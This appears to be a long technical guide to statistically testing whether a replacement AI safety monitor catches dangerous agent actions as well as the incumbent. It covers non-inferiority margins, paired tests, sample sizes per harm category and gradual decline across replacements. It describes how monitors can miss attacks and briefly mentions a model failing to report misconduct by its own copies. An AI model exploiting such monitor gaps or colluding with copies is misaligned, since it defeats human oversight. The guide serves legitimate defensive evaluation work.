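A test set for monitors has this fault if it contains too many obvious cases. Suppose the operator adds 400 obvious attacks, which every model catches, to the 200 dangerous actions in the example. Successor A still loses 20 catches and gains 2, but its fall in sensitivity shrinks from 9 points to 3. The lower bound on the change in sensitivity becomes −4.3 points, so the successor passes a test with a 5-point margin that it would otherwise fail.

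The European Medicines Agency considers a three-group trial of the new drug, the old drug and a placebo the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. Testing a bad monitor on recorded cases harms nobody, so the operator can include a deliberately weakened one and confirm that the test rejects it. This could be the incumbent with its threshold raised until it misses a tenth of what it used to catch.

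### The paired test on dangerous cases

Most drug trials give each patient only one of the treatments, but two monitors can read the same cases. Let b be the number of lost catches, g the number of gained catches and n the number of dangerous cases. The change in sensitivity is

(g − b) / n

and its standard error is

√(b + g − (g − b)² / n) / n

The lower 95% bound is the change minus 1.645 standard errors.

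| | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lost catches (b) | 20 | 1 |
| Gained catches (g) | 2 | 15 |
| Change in sensitivity | −9.0 points | +7.0 points |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Lower 95% bound | −12.7 points | +3.8 points |
| Test with a 5-point margin | Fails | Passes |

B's lower bound is above zero, so the data also show that B catches more than the incumbent. The FDA lets researchers draw this stronger conclusion from a non-inferiority trial without further correction.

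If the operator treated the two results as coming from separate sets of cases, B's standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 1.9. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate that this mistake would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in comparisons of a language model with an optimised version of itself.

McNemar's test uses the same changed verdicts to check for any difference in sensitivity. If two monitors were equally sensitive, each changed verdict on a dangerous case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of 20 or more losses among A's 22 changes would then be about 1 in 16,500, and the chance of 15 or more gains among B's 16 changes would be about 1 in 3,900.

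This makes McNemar's test good at detecting harm. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to find models that got worse when engineers made them cheaper to run. On about 20,000 benchmark questions, it detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 percentage points. An operator might accept a loss that small in exchange for a lower price. With only a few dozen cases, the same test could miss an unacceptable loss. A non-inferiority test checks whether the loss is smaller than the margin, which is what the operator needs to know.

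### Tango's method for small counts

The standard error above is unreliable when few verdicts change. If a successor matched the incumbent on every dangerous case, b and g would both be zero, so the standard error would also be zero and the successor would pass even with a single test case.

Tango avoids this by calculating the uncertainty as it would be if the true loss were equal to the margin. Since such a loss would eventually produce changed verdicts, their absence from a small sample doesn't count as certainty. When no verdict changes, Tango's lower bound is

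−z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.645 for a 95% bound. With one case, the bound is −73 points. To pass a 5-point test with no changed verdicts, a successor needs at least 52 dangerous cases. When the margin is zero, Tango's test is the same as McNemar's.

Tango also ran simulations in which the new treatment was exactly 10 points worse, which was the margin, so a good test should have passed it about 5% of the time. With 30 pairs of results, a test based on the simpler standard error passed it up to 18.7% of the time. The error was greatest when the new treatment never succeeded where the old one failed. Tango's own test passed it 4% to 5% of the time.

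For the counts in the example, Tango's method gives lower bounds of −13.2 points for A and +4.2 for B, so A still fails and B still passes. But an operator who tests each category of harm separately should use Tango's method, because each category may have only a few changed verdicts.

### A separate test for false alarms

The European Medicines Agency also describes non-inferiority tests for side effects, which check that a new treatment doesn't increase a risk by more than an acceptable amount. A monitor's false alarms are comparable to side effects, and the operator can test them with the same formula on the harmless cases.

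Successor B raises 224 new false alarms and clears 60 old ones among 9,800 harmless actions. Its false-alarm rate rises by 164 / 9,800, or 1.67 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The upper 95% bound is 1.95 points, so B passes a test with a 2-point margin and fails one with a 1-point margin. Successor A passes both tests because its false-alarm rate falls slightly.

B is clearly worse than the incumbent on this measure even when it passes, since the lower bound for the increase is 1.4 points. "Non-inferior" means only that the loss is smaller than the margin. *TAME* (2026) warns that small losses accumulate when an operator accepts one at each replacement.

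B's result also depends on the confidence level. The calculation above gives a successor at the margin a 5% chance of passing, but drug regulators normally allow only 2.5%. At that level, B's upper bound is 2.01 points, just over the 2-point margin, so B fails. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports similar near misses for coding models compressed to use less memory. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value (the chance that a model exactly at the margin would do this well) was 0.051 for two model sizes, against a limit of 0.05.

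The FDA may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, because M2 is a matter of judgement, but it is much stricter about M1. An operator could be equally flexible if someone records the reasons. Changing the margin after seeing the results is more dangerous, because the operator can then choose one that lets the preferred model pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer language models by altering their internal signals, labels its analysis using a 7-point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the main results were known.

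The successor has to pass tests of both sensitivity and false alarms, because it could pass one of them just by flagging everything or nothing. Running two tests usually calls for a stricter error limit on each, but Zhang and colleagues explain why this is unnecessary when both must be passed. An unacceptable successor exceeds at least one of the margins. To be accepted, it would have to pass the test for that margin by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests it also has to pass. Stricter limits would be necessary if passing either test were enough. Requiring both does give a good successor two chances to fail through bad luck.

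### Deriving the margins from the cost ratio

The operator can use the cost ratio c to choose the two margins so that using up either one does equal harm:

false-alarm margin = c × sensitivity margin × (dangerous cases / harmless cases)

In the example, a 5-point drop in sensitivity means 10 more misses. With c = 20, these are as bad as 200 false alarms, or 2.04% of the 9,800 harmless actions. A 5-point margin for sensitivity therefore corresponds to a 2-point margin for false alarms. If c were 10, the corresponding false-alarm margin would be about 1 point, and B would fail.

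This margin, like the break-even cost ratio, depends on the share of dangerous actions in real traffic. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and c is 20, the false-alarm margin falls to 0.1 points, and B exceeds it many times over. An operator who kept the 2-point margin would accept twenty times as much harm from false alarms as from misses.

Separate margins also ignore gains, so B's 14 additional catches can't make up for too many false alarms. The alternative is to test the total loss, as the DISCERN procedure does with its average loss. With a c of 20, each gained or lost catch counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, and B's changed verdicts lower the total loss by 116. That weighting makes the standard error large, at 82, so the upper 95% bound is an increase of 19. The log is therefore not enough to show that B has a lower loss than the incumbent, but it does rule out a large increase.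 For A, the estimated increase is 348 and the upper bound is 502.

A single test that combines both kinds of error would let a very large gain on one hide a serious loss on the other. An operator who wants to prevent this can keep separate margins and adjust the successor's threshold instead. With its threshold raised by one point, B has 230 false alarms and 21 misses. Its false-alarm rate is then 0.35 points above the incumbent's, and its sensitivity is 4.5 points higher. B would pass both the 5-point test for sensitivity and the 1-point test for false alarms, no matter which individual verdicts changed to produce those totals. The operator would then have to confirm the result on the held-back cases.

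### Margins in recent studies of AI models

Researchers have begun to use non-inferiority tests to decide whether a cheaper or modified AI model is good enough. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) applied one to a safety measure. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Using even fewer makes a model faster but can also make it more likely to answer harmful requests. To counter this, they use the normal number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that.

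On 889 held-out harmful requests, using fewer experts throughout raised the share of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points in three models. With the remedy, the increase was 0.6 to 2.6 points. All three estimates were within the 3-point margin, but only two models passed the non-inferiority test, which requires the upper bound of the estimate to be within the margin too.

Potraghloo and colleagues also reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, and the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points. If the margin is smaller than this random variation, the test could reject a model that hadn't changed.

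Other studies justify their margins in different ways. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* also uses 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain it found from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) allows a loss of only 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. The paper justifies this margin as too small to matter in practice, about a tenth of the effect under study, and similar to the variation between training runs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tests how well judges notice planted errors in medical tasks, set a margin of 0.05 in advance for its equivalence tests. None of these margins can be applied directly to a safety monitor, because the right margin depends on the consequences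 of a miss.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) comes closest to the paired tests on A and B. It describes an automatic gate for changes to the software around an AI agent that flags cases in a lending business. The gate applies the same standard error to misses and false alarms separately. A change must significantly reduce the kind of error that prompted it, and at most 0.5% of the cases that were right before may become wrong. Random variation would make a limit of zero impossible to meet. Because the gate requires an improvement, it is stricter than a non-inferiority test and would block a cheaper model that was only as good as the current one.

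All these comparisons need labels, but *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests for non-inferiority on unlabelled data. It compares one model's accuracy on new data with its accuracy on the original test set. It uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then checks whether average accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a lack of evidence never counts as a pass. On a set of satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. After replacing the model, an operator could use a similar test to notice that traffic has changed. But the test measures overall accuracy, which hardly changes when a monitor starts to miss rare dangerous actions, and the test fails if the monitor is confidently wrong.

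### Where a monitor differs from a drug

A non-inferiority test measures how well the successor handles attacks that people have already collected, but attackers can start looking for new weaknesses on the day the successor goes into use. If someone finds a phrasing that the successor always marks as safe, it will miss every attack that uses that phrasing, however high the lower bound on its sensitivity was in the test. Red-teaming before the switch can reduce this risk but not remove it.

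Even without an attacker, a guarantee can fail when the traffic changes. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. They set a threshold on English text so that at least 95% of the decisions above it would be right. When they used the same threshold for 51 other combinations of language and region, the guarantee held in only 8. Ordinary typing errors also broke it. In a separate test, one model needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples, depending on the subject, to become non-inferior to another. On one dataset, no number they tried was enough.

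Confidence bounds also assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the monitor will process in use. The dangerous test cases come from past incidents, planted failures and red-teaming, so the bounds describe performance on that mixture. They account for chance variation in which cases were sampled from the mixture, but not for the possibility that real attacks differ from it.

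The cases may not be independent either. One incident can produce several nearly identical records, and a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends keeping related tasks together when estimating uncertainty in tests of security systems, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for two models on such clustered data. If the changed verdicts in the example came in groups of five near-copies, the standard error would be about 2.2 (√5) times as large, and B's lower bound would fall from +3.8 points to about −0.1. B would still pass with a 5-point margin, but the operator could no longer conclude that it catches more than the incumbent.

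## How many dangerous cases are needed, across harm categories and candidates

The 200 dangerous actions in the example are enough to show that Successor B's overall sensitivity has not fallen by 5 points. They are too few to show that B almost never misses an action the incumbent catches, or that it detects each kind of harm as well as the incumbent does.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a successor repeats all 170 of the incumbent's catches. It may still have a weakness that these cases happened not to expose. Let p be its true loss rate, meaning the share of the incumbent's catches that it would lose over a very large number of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no loss among n of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit for p is the value at which that chance is only 5%:

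(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no losses among 170 catches, the true loss rate could still be 3/170, or about 1.8%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the exact version, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small studies in which no patient suffers a side effect. They also repeat an older warning that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small study can make people unreasonably optimistic. An operator can use the same formula to calculate how many catches to collect.

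**Catches needed to rule out a given loss rate with 95% confidence**

| Loss rate to rule out | If the successor loses none | If it loses one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the incumbent catches 85% of dangerous actions, the operator would need about 3,500 of them to obtain 2,995 catches. Successor B missed one of 170 dangerous actions that the incumbent caught, so its true loss rate could be as high as 2.8%.

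A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence against a common fault than against a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time, but a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% would get one 59% of the time.

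Near-copies of the same incident weaken the evidence further. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 170 catches came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 89 independent cases, and the upper limit would rise from 1.8% to more than 3%. Running the successor ten times on each case doesn't add independent cases, because the repeated runs test the same action.

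### Losses within one category of harm

If the 200 dangerous actions are split evenly across eight categories of harm, each category has only 25. Even if both models catch all 25 in a category, the successor's true loss rate there could still be 11%. Ruling out a 5% loss rate in every category would take 59 incumbent catches in each, or 472 in total, with the successor missing none of them.

Researchers in other fields face the same limit. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to age and gender groups as well as to all patients together. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a planned non-inferiority study with about 500 AI interactions in each subject area, which is enough for an overall test. Dividing those 500 among 27 subgroups leaves about 18 in each, so the subgroup results would be exploratory.

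### Three rules for accepting a successor

An operator with several categories can set a tolerance for each one and then apply any of three rules, which Zhang and colleagues compare:

1. **Accept on the estimate.** The successor passes if its measured loss is within the tolerance in every category.
2. **Accept unless harm is detected.** It fails only if the data show that its true loss exceeds the tolerance in some category.
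3. **Accept only if non-inferiority is shown.** It passes only if the data show that its true loss is within the tolerance in every category.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 percentage points, and in one category the successor loses 2 of 25 catches and gains none. The successor passes under the first rule because the measured loss is 8 points. It also passes under the second rule because two losses are too few to conclude that the true loss is above 10 points. It fails under the third rule because the true loss could be as high as 23 points.

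Zhang and colleagues simulated the three rules with 512 cases per category and a tolerance of 2 points. The harmful update was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent in one category and 8 points better in all the others. They also simulated a good update that was 1 point better in every category. Each figure in the table comes from 20,000 trials.

**How often each simulated update was accepted**

| Number of categories | Harmful update, on the estimate | Harmful update, unless harm is detected | Harmful update, only if non-inferior | Good update, only if non-inferior |
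|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.2% | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 40.9% | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The second rule gets worse as categories are added. With 32 categories, a good update has 32 chances to look harmful by accident, so the researchers required stronger evidence of harm in each one. That correction also made real harm harder to detect.

The simulated decline was only slightly beyond the tolerance, so accepting this update would do little more damage than the operator had already agreed to risk. The second rule would catch a large decline more often, but it can still miss one when data are scarce, as in the earlier example where an update with a 20-point drop had a 56% chance of release.

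### More categories make a good successor harder to accept

The non-inferiority rule, like the paired tests of sensitivity and false alarms, needs no correction for the number of categories, because the successor has to pass in all of them. Correcting anyway makes a good successor more likely to fail. When Zhang and colleagues divided the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of categories, the good update's chance of passing fell from 69% to 16% with eight categories, and from 24% to zero with 32.

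Even without a correction, a good successor is more likely to fail at least one test when there are more categories. If it has a 96% chance of passing each of 32 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.96^32, or 27%. The FDA describes the same trade-off in drug trials. Requiring a trial to succeed on several measures at once makes a false success less likely, but researchers may miss more real benefits.

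The good update is more likely to pass when each category has more cases. With 128 cases per category, it passed 48% of the time when there was one category and 0.4% of the time when there were eight. With 2,048 per category, it passed essentially every time, even with 32 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their procedure on real data, a public set of handwritten digits, and it kept the incumbent in every run. They trained small neural networks to read the digits, trained them further, and tested blends of the old and new versions. A blend passed only if the test showed that its accuracy had fallen by no more than 3 points on each of the ten digits. In the five runs where the further training covered all ten digits, the blends averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the incumbents, but none passed.

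The test had only 35 to 37 cases per digit. It would have needed roughly 6,700, because it was very cautious and did not use how rarely the two versions disagreed. A less cautious test would also have needed more cases than were available. By the exact formula, ruling out a 3% loss takes 99 cases per digit, even if the new version gets everything right that the old one did.

### Trying several candidates on the same cases

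A correction is necessary when the operator tests several successors on the same cases and will accept any that passes, because each unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives figures for drug trials in which success on any one measure is enough. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% with two independent measures and 22% with ten.

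In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave the operator 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Accepting any candidate that passed the test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the test's 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

An operator can test this many candidates without noticing, because each combination of model, threshold and instructions is a separate candidate. Five models with four thresholds and three versions of the instructions make 60 candidates. Versions of one model tend to pass or fail together, so the risk rises with the number of candidates, but more slowly than if they were independent.

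The operator can also limit the risk without dividing the 5%. It can fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Alternatively, it can use the tuning cases to choose one candidate and test only that one on the held-back cases.

This choice would determine whether Successor B passes. If the operator tests both A and B and divides the 5% equally, each is tested at 2.5%, and at that level B narrowly failed the false-alarm test with a 2-point margin. If the operator chooses B on the tuning cases and tests it alone, B can be tested at the full 5%, and it passes.

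### Sample size depends on how often the monitors disagree

Requiring no losses at all is stricter than most operators need. If gained catches may offset lost ones, the number of cases depends on how often the two monitors disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula for checking whether a compressed model is equivalent to the original. For a non-inferiority test of sensitivity, it becomes

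dangerous cases needed = 6.18 × disagreement rate on dangerous cases / margin²

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence bound and 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of passing. The formula assumes that the two monitors are equally sensitive. If the successor is actually less sensitive, the operator has to subtract the true loss in sensitivity from the margin before squaring the margin. If it is more sensitive, the operator adds the gain instead.

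B and the incumbent disagree on 16 of the 200 dangerous actions, or 8%. At that rate, the approximate numbers are:

| True change in sensitivity | With a 5-point margin | With a 2-point margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 points better | 100 | 310 |
| No change | 200 | 1,240 |
| 1 point worse | 310 | 4,950 |
| 2 points worse | 550 | No number is enough |

The 200 dangerous actions in the log are therefore just enough to test an equally good successor with a 5-point margin. Testing eight categories separately would take 200 actions in each to give the successor an 80% chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing all eight would be only 17% (0.8^8). Raising that chance to 80% would take about 410 actions per category, or roughly 3,300 in total.

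These numbers would be even higher if the two monitors were tested on different cases. At a sensitivity of 85%, each monitor would need about 630 dangerous actions instead of 200. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that ignoring the pairing would typically multiply the number of test questions needed by 4.2, and by 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller saving from pairing, a median factor of 2.15, in 40 comparisons among five models, some from different companies. A compressed model usually agrees with its original more closely than two separately trained models agree with each other. An operator who moves to another company's model should plan for the smaller saving.

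Sample-size calculators can lead operators to underestimate how many dangerous cases they need. Many are designed for separate groups, and users may adjust the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. Kotawala shows that with three of five common formulas and programs, this adjustment gives about half the number needed, such as 515 cases instead of 1,028.

The number of cases needed can rise much further when results cluster by subject. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a ranking based on 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair, the estimated number of questions needed to detect the difference rose from 432 to 13,621 after Kotawala accounted for the gap coming mainly from certain subjects. A monitor's losses could cluster in the same way if it handles most harms well but is weak on one.

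The operator can add cases in stages and stop when the result is clear, provided it uses a method that allows for repeated checking, such as the DISCERN protocol. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of models this way and could tell 76% of them apart, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated only 55%. Repeated checking increases the number of cases needed for close comparisons, however. In Kotawala's analysis, a threshold that stays valid under continuous checking roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

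### What to do when cases are scarce

Merging similar categories takes the least work of the options. If an operator combines leaks of passwords, personal data and source code, three categories of 25 cases become one of 75, and the largest loss rate compatible with finding no losses falls from 11% to about 4%. But if the successor misses 5 of the 25 password leaks and nothing else, the 20% loss rate for password leaks shows up as only 7% in the merged category. The operator should decide which categories to merge before seeing the results, and keep the most severe harms separate.

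The operator can also look for a sharp decline in any of the original categories. Kübler and colleagues compared ways of combining results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the cases was best at detecting a general decline, while a test based on the largest drop was best when only one benchmark was affected. For one compressed model, overall accuracy had fallen by 0.11 points and the pooled test found no significant decline, but the largest-drop test did (p = 0.014). Both tests look for evidence of a decline, so passing them doesn't show that a successor is non-inferior. The operator can still use them to decide where to collect more cases.

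Constructed cases can fill harm categories that have almost no real incidents, but they add little if they are all alike. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This suggests that several hundred constructed prompts may cover only a narrow range. It doesn't show how closely the harmful prompts resemble real attacks, because most of the users weren't attacking anything.

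A skilled red team may provide more evidence than a large set of fixed cases. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the unsafe model fails on one fixed prompt in 1,000 and the safe model on one in 2,000, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many attacks the team attempts. A campaign also provides little evidence if the team would break a good monitor almost as often as a bad one, so the team should first try the same methods on monitors of known quality.

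The operator can also widen the margin, as long as it says so and can defend the larger loss. With 25 catches in a category, a successor that loses none of them could still have a true loss of up to about 11%. Some operators may accept that for unauthorised restarts of test servers, but few would for leaks of customers' passwords. If the operator can't justify the wider margin, Singh recommends reporting the measured difference with its confidence interval and not calling the models equivalent. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

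If none of these options provides enough evidence, the operator can keep the incumbent, as Zhang and colleagues' procedure does automatically. This avoids an unproven change but gives up any improvement the successor would have brought. Rejecting B, for example, could mean missing 14 more dangerous actions in every 200. Keeping the incumbent is possible only while the provider still offers it.

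## Making the switch and keeping later replacements from adding up to a decline

A successor that has passed tests on recorded cases still has to perform acceptably on live traffic. The operator can run both monitors at once for a while and use that time to make records it will need for every later replacement.

### Running both monitors on live traffic

During the overlap, both monitors read everything, but only the incumbent's verdicts take effect. The FDA calls this shadow deployment in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The device runs in a live clinical workflow without affecting patient care, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is considering shadow deployment as one way to confirm that a device works in practice, along with tests on real patients'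 past data and clinical studies.

A parallel run shows the operator how fast the successor is, what it costs, how often its replies are unreadable and how much work it creates for reviewers. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous in live traffic, the incumbent in the example would flag about 208 of every 10,000 actions and Successor B about 376. The reviewers' queue would grow by about 80%, compared with 49% on the test log, where dangerous actions are much more common.

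The operator learns much less about sensitivity, because ten thousand live actions contain only about 10 dangerous ones. Both monitors would have to process about 200,000 live actions to cover as many dangerous ones as the test log contains.

Another difficulty is that when the incumbent monitor blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and nobody sees what the blocked action would have done. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a similar problem with a blood test for cancer. Doctors and patients act on the result, which may make it impossible to check whether the result was right.

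Strict shadow deployment would also mean ignoring the successor when it alone flags a password leak. It is safer to send the flags that only the successor raises to reviewers, without telling them which monitor raised them. The reviewers can then stop the leak, and their decisions provide reference labels. With B, this would add about 229 reviews per 10,000 live actions, of which fewer than one on average would involve a dangerous action.

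### Accept, hold or escalate

The operator should write down what will count as success before the parallel run starts. The SURE procedure for reviewing model updates ends in release, block or escalation, and an operator replacing a monitor could use a similar set of outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The successor passes both non-inferiority tests and the must-catch list, and reviewers can handle its flags | The successor takes over, and the incumbent stays ready in case of trouble |
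| Hold | The evidence is too weak to decide | The incumbent stays in charge while the operator collects more cases |
| Escalate | The successor repeatedly clears a must-catch case, or misses something severe in live traffic | A named person decides and records the reasons |

A hold needs an end date, because the incumbent's weaknesses remain during the hold. The rules should also name the person who decides on escalated cases, preferably someone whose budget doesn't benefit from a cheaper model.

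### Keeping both monitors

An operator can preserve all of the incumbent's catches by keeping both monitors after the switch and flagging an action whenever either one flags it. Flagging an action only when both monitors do removes many false alarms but adds misses.

**Ways to combine the incumbent and Successor B on the invented log**

| Rule | Dangerous actions caught (of 200) | False alarms | Lowest error cost when c is |
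|---|---:|---:|---|
| Incumbent alone | 170 | 196 | Never |
| Flag only if both do | 169 | 136 | Below 15 |
| B alone | 184 | 360 | 15 to 60 |
| Flag if either does | 185 | 420 | Above 60 |

Running the incumbent alongside B catches one more dangerous action but brings back the 60 false alarms that B had cleared. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the limits of 15 and 60 rise to about 300 and 1,200. These figures exclude the cost of running a second monitor, which would probably cancel the savings if the operator chose the successor for its price.

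Running both monitors and flagging anything that either one flags is more attractive as a temporary measure. For the first few weeks, it protects against weaknesses in the successor that the tests missed. If the operator makes it permanent and adds another monitor at each replacement, false alarms accumulate, just as they do under a ban on clearing old flags.

Keeping an older model in use, as OpenAI does, also guards against a new model that fails to report misconduct by its own copies. But if two monitors from the same company make the same mistakes, they provide less protection than two whose mistakes differ.

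### Sending only the riskiest cases back

Selective fallback takes less compute because it runs the incumbent only on the cases where the successor seems most likely to be wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with pairs of open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. After each update, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the older model, ranking them either by the new model's confidence or by a signal that compared the two versions.

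They highlight three cases:

| Task | Negative flips caught using confidence | Negative flips caught using the comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maths problems, Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Coding tasks, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Coding tasks, Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Only the Gemma case produced a clear net gain, and accuracy rose by just 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 problems. Going back to the older model also discards answers that only the newer one got right, which left no clear benefit in the other two cases. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance might do worse.

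Negative flips are hard to identify in live use partly because they require the old model to have been right, which nobody knows at that point. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Among all questions it scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong.

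Operators who rent a closed model usually can't calculate these signals, because they depend on the model's internal values. They could instead use the severity score and send the incumbent any case that the successor cleared with a score just below the threshold. At the rates for GPT-5.6, reading 10,000 cases with Luna costs about $230, and rereading 1,000 of them with Sol adds $115. The total is less than a third of the $1,150 for Sol alone. But this helps only with near misses, so if Successor A gives a password theft a score of 2, the case never goes back to the incumbent.

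### How small losses add up

A monitor can also get steadily worse even if every replacement passes a sound test. A non-inferiority test permits a small loss, and if each successor becomes the standard for the next, the losses accumulate. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Suppose an operator replaces its monitor four times and loses 2 points of sensitivity each time:

| | Sensitivity | Change from the previous monitor | Change from the first monitor |
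|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First monitor | 85% | – | – |
| First replacement | 83% | −2 points | −2 points |
| Second replacement | 81% | −2 points | −4 points |
| Third replacement | 79% | −2 points | −6 points |
| Fourth replacement | 77% | −2 points | −8 points |

Each successor is well within a 5-point margin of the one before it, but after the last replacement the monitor misses 46 of every 200 dangerous actions instead of 30.

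Collecting more test cases makes this outcome more likely. With 550 dangerous cases, each successor has about an 80% chance of passing, so all four pass about 41% of the time. With 2,000 cases, each is almost certain to pass, because the test correctly shows that the latest loss is smaller than 5 points. The problem is that the test compares each successor only with the model it replaces.

Feng and colleagues simulated this process for diagnostic software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates. Each update had to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), with a 5-point margin, and better on at least one. In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but after two updates both measures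 were 1.25 points lower.

When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, it accepted about nine on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 21.3% to 28.1%. When it compared every update with the original version, sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

Comparing updates only with the original also has a weakness, as another simulation showed. The updates improved for the first 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The original software had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so later versions could get much worse and still pass. Under this rule, the regulator accepted more than 40 updates, and sensitivity ended at 74.9%. Comparing with the latest approved version instead gave a sensitivity of 80.1%.

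Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and rejecting it as soon as it fails one comparison. Combined with limits on the error rate, this kept sensitivity at 77.8% in the first simulation and 79.9% in the second. However, it slows progress when updates are good. In a simulation where each new version improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% when updates were compared only with the latest version and 79.0% when every update was accepted.

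### Keeping a fixed standard

The simplest protection against gradual decline is to require the same minimum sensitivity at every replacement. With a minimum of 80%, the third replacement above, at 79%, would be unacceptable whatever its predecessor had scored. But enforcing a minimum takes a lot of evidence. To have an 80% chance of showing that a monitor with a true sensitivity of 83% is above 80%, evaluators would need to test it on roughly 1,000 dangerous cases.

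The operator can get more from its test cases by keeping a frozen record of the first monitor. Before switching that monitor off, the operator stores its verdicts and severity scores on every case, preferably from several runs. Each successor then reads the same cases, and the operator compares its results with the stored ones case by case, even if the first monitor no longer exists. In the chain above, the third replacement is 6 points below the first monitor, so it has less than a 5% chance of passing a 5-point test against the frozen record. The second is 4 points below and, with 550 cases, would pass about one time in five at best.

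Each accepted successor needs a frozen record too. Suppose B takes over with a sensitivity of 92%, and the next candidate has 81%. That candidate is within 5 points of the original incumbent's 85%, but 11 points below B. If the operator compared candidates only with the first record, it could lose everything it had gained from B.

Frozen records go out of date because their cases come from older agents and attacks. At each replacement, the operator should add recent cases and record the current monitor's verdicts on them. The operator can't get verdicts from a monitor the provider has already retired, so comparisons with the earliest monitors will always depend on the oldest cases.

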